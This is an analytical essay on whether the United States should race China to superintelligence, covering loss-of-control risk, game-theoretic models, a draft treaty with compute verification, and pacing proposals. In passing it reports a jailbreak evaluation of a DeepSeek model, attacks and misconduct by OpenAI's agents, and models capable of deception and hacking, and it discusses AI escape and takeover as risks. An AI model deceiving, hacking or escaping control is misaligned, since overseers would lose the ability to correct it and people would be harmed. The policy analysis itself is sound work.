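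The remaining version is that a lead gives time for safety work. It assumes that m is high enough to worry about and that extra time reduces it. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to use part of its lead during the intelligence explosion, perhaps by pausing for six months or moving much of its compute to alignment research. It could do this with a two-year lead, but with only two months it would have no margin and would almost certainly keep racing. Anthropic likewise expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without proper safety work and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

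This version takes loss of control most seriously, but it works only if the leader really does slow down. Suppose that hurrying to build the lead adds 3 percentage points to m, and that using the lead to slow down later would remove 10. Building the lead then lowers m on average only if the chance of slowing down is above 30 per cent. A government that has spent years arguing that every month of delay helps China may find it hard to delay for six months.

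Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to provide the time instead. He argues that if a few months could be decisive, each side would be too tempted to cheat. He would have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, which he calls the only approach "that's been shown to work". But the American nuclear monopoly ended after only four years, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. The non-proliferation regime came later and restrained mainly countries without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence that a leader can impose terms on its chief rival.

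### Control as a condition of victory

A state gains nothing from reaching superintelligence first if it cannot control what it has built. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state with a controlled superintelligence might place itself at the top of a global hierarchy, but they warn that an uncontrolled superintelligence might take that position instead.

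The expected-loss formula includes this condition because g counts only if people keep control, so a country gains less from reaching superintelligence first when loss of control is more likely. Suppose that racing cuts g from 30 to 10 per cent and leaves m unchanged. Racing then lowers the overall chance of defeat by 17 percentage points if m is 15 per cent, but by only 5 points if m is 75 per cent, the figure the AI Futures Project uses as its example for full speed.

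The usual reply is that restraint would leave the danger to someone more careless. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks which American companies are working to prevent, and could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". Bauschard accuses him of assuming that AI would obey China, but the passage does not quite assume that. If Amodei is right, slowing down might not reduce m at all.

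Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers take less care than American ones. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how models responded to openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These results are good evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of its AI, because a model that refuses malicious requests may still be misaligned.

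The reply also depends on a rival trying to build superintelligence. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as aiming to spread AI through industry and public services rather than build AGI. Their priorities could change, especially if they came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Until they do, an American slowdown is less likely to let China build superintelligence first, and an American race could give China a reason to start racing too.

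## The case against racing

Many opponents of a race accept what its advocates say about superintelligence but conclude that fear of falling behind cannot justify racing. They argue that if superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, hurrying to build it could provoke a war, make loss of control more likely and give a handful of people enormous power at home. If it would not allow such dominance, then in their view a country could survive coming second and has little reason to take those risks.

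### How a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop the argument on the assumption that the advantage is decisive. They borrow two premises from advocates of racing: superintelligence would let its first owner overpower any other military, and states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. To overpower a nuclear state, the owner would have to eliminate that state's ability to retaliate, and do so too suddenly for others to keep up. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow from these premises, without defending them.

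A rival that shared these beliefs would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the attack might not happen and find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide the project, but something so large would probably be discovered. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

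Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to such an attack, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and nuclear powers are wary of striking each other. They also describe less direct ways a race could lead to war. It would speed up military automation, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Countries can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two of them could go to war with each believing it would win. Nobody has measured these risks, but even a small one affects the comparison. In the first example of the expected-loss model, if racing also added a 5 per cent chance of a war as bad as defeat, the break-even ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.5.

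Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if superintelligence could give a country a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the country that built it if it escaped control, which is hard to dispute. Loss of control would be more likely because, to give such an advantage, the system would have to improve very fast around the level of superintelligence, and control methods that worked on weaker systems might fail before researchers could replace them. The need for such fast improvement is less certain, because a country might instead pull ahead gradually. Katzke and Futerman think that unlikely, since rivals would notice and would copy the work or interfere.

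*Against racing to AGI* explains why speed itself hampers safety research. If a race doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it, so they learn less about each one. Much of their work consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and a warning is of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. Advocates of racing reply that researchers need more capable models to learn how to align them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work, but they point out that some dangers also call for laws and treaties, which better models can't speed up much. For example, alignment would not stop a ruler from misusing an obedient system.

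Katzke and Futerman extend that worry to the United States. If superintelligence gave the country a decisive advantage over foreign armies, it would give the company, project leader or security agency in charge a similar advantage over everyone else in the country. A secret, hurried project would leave little time for public oversight. Americans who race to protect democracy might therefore lose it even if they win. In the expected-loss model, this risk reduces K, the loss from defeat compared with winning, because it makes winning worse. If winning carried a 30 per cent chance of dictatorship at home, and people thought this as bad as foreign domination, K would be 30 per cent smaller.

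At most one side can win a race, and the United States might lose, which is the outcome that advocates of racing fear. Rendall and colleagues list this as the first of three dangers, alongside war and loss of control. They see little sign in China's public words or actions that it is racing to superintelligence, though this can't rule out a secret programme. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it loosened export controls to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The paper by Rendall and colleagues shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

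The argument is weakest for advantages that are serious but not decisive. A country with much better hacking tools could badly damage a rival's power grid without being able to conquer that rival. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from ordinary technological competition, which they don't object to. A government that worries about its power grid can accept their argument and still want models good enough to protect the grid, which doesn't require building the first superintelligence.

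### Why restraint might hold

Katzke and Futerman argue that the contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Each side likes joint restraint best, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Whether a state races therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country would race whatever its rival did, even if racing was bad for everyone.

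They illustrate this with scores in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these preferences does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. *Against racing to AGI* starts from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and reaches a trust dilemma in stages. The last column of the table shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before a state does better by holding back too.

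| Scores | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 11% |
| *Against racing to AGI*, starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing always better |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing always better |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Equal only at 100% |
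| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only the order of their scores, so the percentages are illustrative. In their table, racing remains the best choice even after they point out the dangers of a race and question whether the winner would dominate. At that stage, a state that races is never worse off than one that holds back, and it is better off if its rival races too. Restraint becomes attractive only when they raise the score for holding back together from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the remaining risks. Someone who expects little from joint safety work or enforceable rules has no reason to accept the higher score.

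The score for racing alone is also crucial. Aschenbrenner would presumably put it above the score for joint restraint, because he expects the United States to control its superintelligence and use it well. Katzke and Futerman put it far lower because they expect a lone racer to face attack, loss of control or a seizure of power at home. If two governments disagree about this score, one may be in a trust dilemma while the other is in a prisoner's dilemma. The government in the prisoner's dilemma will race even if it fully trusts the other to hold back.

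Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States would build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it chooses the smaller risk and builds. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision. The decision might also change if the United States considered losing control worse than Chinese dominance. If a Chinese project also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the United States should hold back once it considered losing control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

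*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, although many advocates of racing believe that China will do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race. As evidence that no full race was under way in mid-2025, they note that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight.

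### The demand for a halt

Some opponents of racing want governments to ban superintelligence for now. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If they are right, nobody can win the race, because neither China nor the United States could control the superintelligence it built.

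Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite both and draft a treaty to put such a ban into effect. They work at the same institute, but their case does not depend on extinction being certain, because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of it unacceptable. They also don't propose that the United States stop alone, because they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

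Their treaty would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition, each with a veto. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would watch the facilities with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matched. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

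The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because limits on computing power weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After two years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

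Defenders could keep using existing AI models on monitored chips, for example to search a hospital's software for flaws, and scientists could still build specialised systems for medicine. The article on training in Scher and colleagues' draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe". It does not name cyber defence, so a new general model for finding software flaws would have to qualify under the last category. Either the United States or China could veto it, and each would have reason to suspect that the other's defensive model could also be used for attacks. Military and intelligence data centres could have lighter physical inspection and more automated checks, but inspectors would still need to confirm that nobody was using the centres for banned work.

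A halt would therefore affect both attackers and defenders. Hospitals would have more time to patch their software before criminals obtained stronger models, but they wouldn't have stronger models either. Criminals would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can take those back and would limit only how much further training people could give them. They don't think better defences could replace a halt, because some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may favour attackers too heavily. Even where defenders would eventually win, as in software security, attackers might have the advantage first.

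The authors openly concede that their plan has costs:

- The world would give up useful AI capabilities, possibly for decades.
- The United States would lose its technological lead.
- Inspections could reveal sensitive information.
- Industry and financial markets would suffer.
- Governments could abuse their control over chips and their surveillance of researchers.

They reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian abuse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. But they also think developers are not on track to align superintelligence before building it. If so, those few people would not control it for long, and the fairer comparison is between government surveillance and loss of control. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely may well decide that preventing it doesn't justify the surveillance.

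### If one side cheats

If one country secretly breaks a halt, the other could face both dangers. It would have given up its lead and would still be exposed to a hurried, hidden project that might escape control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of such a project and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

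Katzke and Futerman reply that verification need not be perfect. Under their scores, a state can tolerate a good deal of doubt about its rival because joint restraint scores so much higher than a race. However, this holds only if cheating is unattractive. If a lone racer scored 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, and if a lone racer scored more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough.

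In 2024, Katzke and Futerman also expected verification to be fairly easy. They drew on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also expose military secrets. The problem is smaller when the banned technology is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on the banned technology. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see.

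That was more convincing then than it is now. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at such research for this to matter much. Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development suggests this has changed. Inspectors would now have to look more closely at what commercial models were working on, and would see more of the companies' secrets.

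Finding hidden chips is another weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could reliably control known facilities, if necessary by cutting the power, and governments could track new chips because so few companies can make them. But satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and the treaty would require monitoring of any group larger than 16. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

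A cheater with 5,000 hidden H100s, half the number that satellites can reliably detect, could pass the treaty's training limit in a little over two days and complete a run a hundred times larger than the limit in about eight months. This would not necessarily produce superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. But satellites alone could not enforce the treaty, so governments would depend on sales records, spies and whistleblowers to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments tracked all new chips, they would need to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

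Detecting a violation helps only if there is time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that a leader who pauses stays ahead longer than its raw lead suggests, but that growing computing power shortens the warning time. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips remain in use, which preserves their benefits but would also let a country move quickly if it left the agreement. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

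Opponents of racing disagree sharply about how to enforce an agreement not to race. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of the resulting conflict may be enough, since a rational state would not want to cheat if it expected others to comply. But enforcement most needs to deter a government that believes it could control superintelligence and finish before anyone noticed, and such a government would not weigh the outcomes as they do. Yudkowsky has argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate if those failed. Sanctions might stop a small country, but are less likely to stop the United States or China. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to restrain major powers.

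One such idea would let each country switch off the other's AI chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a version in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. This would not require missiles or sanctions, but it would not reach hidden chips, and each country would have to trust the other not to switch off its hospitals' AI during a crisis. The hardware is also not ready, and Scher and colleagues estimate that chip controls able to withstand tampering by a capable state would realistically take two to five years.

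Rendall and colleagues doubt that any limit on capability can last, because better algorithms will probably let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which could help even if a treaty failed, because it would make a cheater less likely to lose control of its superintelligence. Such research would not protect the honest side from a cheater that kept control and used its superintelligence to dominate.

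## The case for slowing down while keeping the lead

Some people who fear both losing control of superintelligence and losing to China want the United States to slow its research while staying in first place. In terms of the expected-loss model, they hope to reduce m, the chance of losing control, while leaving g, the chance of defeat, almost unchanged. If they can, slowing down is the better choice even for someone who thinks defeat by China would be several times worse than loss of control. Amodei's version, the best known, assumes that the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead and still stay first.

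### Amodei's three steps

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei thought in January 2026 that slowing AI was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind, citing AI's growing role in its own development and that summer's attacks by OpenAI's agents.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, much the same access as its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments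 would have to help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance, while the United States kept its export controls on advanced chips.

Amodei doesn't insist on that order, but the later steps depend on the first. A company has little reason to believe that a competitor has slowed down unless someone independent can check from inside. The third step is the most awkward because the United States would be asking China to slow down while denying it the chips it needs to catch up.

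Campaigners called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks it would have achieved little because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents, and were not capable of significant deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can now see how they go wrong and test remedies. He therefore believes that a month of delay would remove more risk now than it would have in 2023.

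The same reasoning could justify waiting longer, since next year's models will be even more informative. He would have to answer that next year's models may also be too dangerous to learn from safely, and his fear of an internet-wide botnet within six to twelve months suggests he believes this.

Amodei still opposes an American halt. In early December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He doubted that such an agreement would last. He preferred a mix of national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation, according to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

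### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November, Amodei turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. It has five parts, which the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, explains as follows:

- Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks each time they began training a model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
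- Government testers or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above certain capability thresholds, companies could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

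The new idea is a waiting period. For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly better model to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without people intervening or understanding what is happening. He sees no harm in the routine research tasks that AI companies have used AI for over the years, such as writing code to filter training data. He would regulate timing because a ban on all use of AI in AI research would go too far, and it would be hard to say exactly which uses were dangerous.

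Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly little. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days.

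Even that estimate assumes that research stops during each wait, but Anthropic's researchers would keep working with the previous model. If each new model made research twice as fast as the last, they would do as much in 14 days with the old model as in seven with the new one, so the six waits would delay progress by only 42 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by six to nine months, less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The waiting period could therefore be only one part of a slowdown.

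Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Amodei calls the measures experiments, so Anthropic can drop them. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) treats the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

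The White House has supported more oversight, but not a slower pace. Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and other companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in September, committing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei welcomed the accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to make it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could pass every audit and still develop AI as fast as it can.

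### A slowdown agreed with China

The AI Futures Project would slow down much more, and jointly with China. In *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The United States and China agree to what Axios' *First look* calls a "verified slowdown". Companies publish all their AI research and keep secret only the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders can then check the companies' safety work, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately let each other keep the ability to wreck their computing power, a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called "mutually assured compute destruction". Progress that might have taken a year would take perhaps a decade.

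This plan gives up the lead that Amodei wants to keep. That could make it more attractive to China, which would have little reason to sign a deal that kept it in second place. The plan also reduces the danger of one company or country controlling everyone else. But an American who thinks that only a clear lead can deter China would see publishing the research as surrender. Kokotajlo and Larsen know that a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China make the plan hard to carry out. Kokotajlo told Axios it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

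In August the AI Futures Project suggested that the United States might begin with domestic rules and negotiate later. Three months later, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a specific rule under which each company could use no more than 15 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by whether they made AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, a company that now uses 64 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable would have to cut that work by about three-quarters. It could use the freed compute to serve more customers, which now takes 19 per cent, or to do more safety research.

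Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to prepare something more durable, such as the 2040 plan or a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. They aren't very confident in the details. Classifying the work will be difficult because research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too. Larsen and Dean would count such research towards the cap.

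### How large the lead is

Most recent estimates put American models less than a year ahead of Chinese ones. Dan Wang, writing in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead. Amodei thinks they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Parekh, and Brookings puts the gap at "several months or more". These estimates may not fully reflect unreleased models. If American companies hold back their best models, as Anthropic is now doing, comparing public models will understate the lead.

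A lead of this size would not last long if China did not slow down too. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and works at half speed for a year. It would make six months' worth of progress while China made twelve, which would erase the lead. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect and the one or two years that Amodei wants are both longer than Wang's estimate of the lead.

China might slow down too, even without an agreement. The AI Futures Project argues that if the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal. If half of China's progress in the example came from copying, and copying slowed in proportion to American research, China would make nine months of progress in the year and the United States would still be three months ahead. This gives some reason to expect China to slow down, but nobody knows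 the true share, so the United States can't count on any particular amount.

The lead in compute is larger. Parrack puts it at about nine to one and Wang at about seven to one. Brookings reports that Chinese laboratories are short of compute because of export controls and limited capital. It notes that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, plans to spend just over $53 billion in three years.

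Neither ratio is precise. If the United States and China held all the chips in Epoch AI's count, split in Parrack's proportion, China would have about 2 million, fewer than the 3.4 million that belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of those 3.4 million are probably not in China, but if even a modest share were, the ratio would change noticeably.

### What the extra compute could buy

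Parrack thinks the United States can slow its research without losing its lead because its advantage in compute would let it speed up again or do more with the models it has.

His nine-to-one ratio compares whole countries. A leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, because American compute is divided among more users. The extra compute lets the laboratory run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers, but research doesn't speed up in proportion, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that research goes about 1.9 times as fast when the two laboratories' models are equally capable. This is close to the square root of 3.5, so on his figures a laboratory needs roughly four times the compute to double the speed of its research.

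The United States could therefore match China's research with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and deployment. If China's total compute is 1 unit, the American total is 9. If each country spends half a unit on research, China has half a unit left to run AI for its economy and armed forces, while the United States has 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much. Parrack's figure of 17 compares what the two countries have left after research, not their total compute.

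The calculation also treats American research as a single project. If five American companies each spent half a unit to keep up with China, they would use 2.5 units in total and still have 6.5 left, 13 times what China had left.

The next table shows how the results change with the national ratio if each laboratory keeps the same share of its country's compute, China uses half its compute for research, and the United States uses the same amount.

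| US compute for each unit of China's | Leading US laboratory's compute edge | Research speed compared with China | Compute left for deployment compared with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (Parrack) | 3.5 | 1.9 | 17 |
| 7 (Wang) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 13 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5 |

The argument still works with Wang's lower ratio of three to one. The United States could then run far more AI than China, but its laboratories would have almost no advantage in research speed.

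A 15 per cent cap on capabilities research would use up most of the American compute advantage, even if that advantage were nine to one. If a Chinese laboratory had one unit of compute and its American counterpart had 3.5, the American laboratory could devote only about half a unit to this research. The two would be about level if the Chinese laboratory spent half its compute on research. If it spent 64 per cent, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, the American laboratory would be roughly 10 per cent slower. The cap might therefore let the United States keep its lead for a time, but would leave little room to increase that lead.

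The record of the past year is harder to reconcile with Parrack's estimate. If American laboratories were doing research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should grow by about eleven months a year. But in 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, and Wang estimates a gap of six to nine months for late 2026. Chinese companies may be making up the difference by copying, or it may be easier to follow than to lead. Compute may also have become so valuable for research only recently, because AI systems have only recently become good researchers. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI improves, and if he is right, the lead should soon start to grow. But if copying is the main explanation, more compute will not help much until American companies stop the leaks.

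Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow a company down at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. A company that paced itself might avoid such setbacks and get just as far in the same time. That is plausible for a modest slowdown, but OpenAI's delays were much shorter than the year or more that Amodei, Larsen and Dean want to gain.

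His argument about deployment is stronger. If American and Chinese models were about equally good, nine times the compute would allow the United States to run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for each Chinese attacker. This advantage would depend on the two countries' models staying roughly equal, because extra defenders would not help against an attack that none of them could recognise.

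### Theft, copying and smuggled chips

A lead in AI is of little use, whether for winning or for buying time to work on safety, if spies can copy the systems behind it. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) says American laboratories are in this position now. In July the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, and Harjas thinks a government's hackers could do much worse. Like Aschenbrenner, he fears that a system that can do AI research will be stolen, which would wipe out the American lead just when the United States most needed time for safety work. He concludes that American companies should not advance the frontier at all until they can keep government hackers out.

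Parrack agrees that the laboratories are not on track to withstand a hostile state. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because that would give them time to improve their security and leave less to steal in the meantime. Anthropic's experience offers some support: while its next model was on hold, it moved more people to security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how much safer Anthropic is, since many of the issues may have been minor and a capable attacker needs only one that the company missed.

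Better security would not stop distillation, because the copier only needs to be able to ask a model questions. Under pacing, American companies would keep releasing models, so Chinese companies could keep collecting answers from them. Anthropic's pause in releases protects its newest models from distillation more directly than slower research would. But the company loses the revenue it would earn by running those models for millions of customers.

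The compute advantage depends on export controls. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, compute is one of the few inputs to AI that is both scarce and controllable, whereas China is strong in data, manufacturing and skilled people. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that the controls were important to preserving American advantages. But according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. Companies can also use chips in another country remotely, without importing them, and the Commerce Department has issued a rule on such access.

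At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $10 billion would buy some 320,000 chips. If Parrack's estimate had missed all of them, China's total would be about 16 per cent higher and the American advantage would fall from 9 to one to about 7.8 to one. Smuggling on that scale matters, but it would have to be several times larger to undo Parrack's argument. Legal sales could do more damage. The United States has already allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, and if it sold China enough chips to bring the ratio down to three to one, it could no longer count on recovering a lost lead. Someone who wants to slow American research therefore has more reason than an advocate of racing to support strict export controls, which Anthropic also supports.

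### If China pools its compute or pulls ahead

Parrack himself raises another objection, that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. The comparison between individual laboratories would then no longer apply. Suppose five American companies shared their country's 9 units equally, giving each 1.8, and China put half of its single unit into one national project. Each American company could match the project by devoting about 28 per cent of its compute to research. But under a 15 per cent cap, it would have only 0.27 units for research, and by the square-root rule it would work at about three-quarters of the project's speed.

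The government could respond by raising the cap or by letting American companies pool their compute. Raising the cap is simpler, but it would allow the speed the cap was meant to prevent. Pooling would need the kind of government help Amodei's second step already requires, and it would concentrate power in one project. Either response would also require American officials to find out about the Chinese project in time.

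They might not, and China might take the lead before they noticed. If the two countries were level and the United States returned to full speed, then at 1.9 times China's pace it could rebuild a six-month lead in about seven months. But the figure of 1.9 assumes that both countries have equally capable models, and better models also speed up research. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times. If a Chinese laboratory had that much help and its American competitor had none, the whole American advantage in compute would be cancelled out. In practice both sides would have some help, so China would need much better models to cancel that advantage. The United States could safely fall a little behind, but it would have to speed up again well before the gap grew that wide.

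### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors when he made them, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November.

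Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, but evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work at a neighbouring desk will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If Anthropic's backers paid the evaluators as much as its staff, the evaluators would hardly be independent either. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen auditing Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

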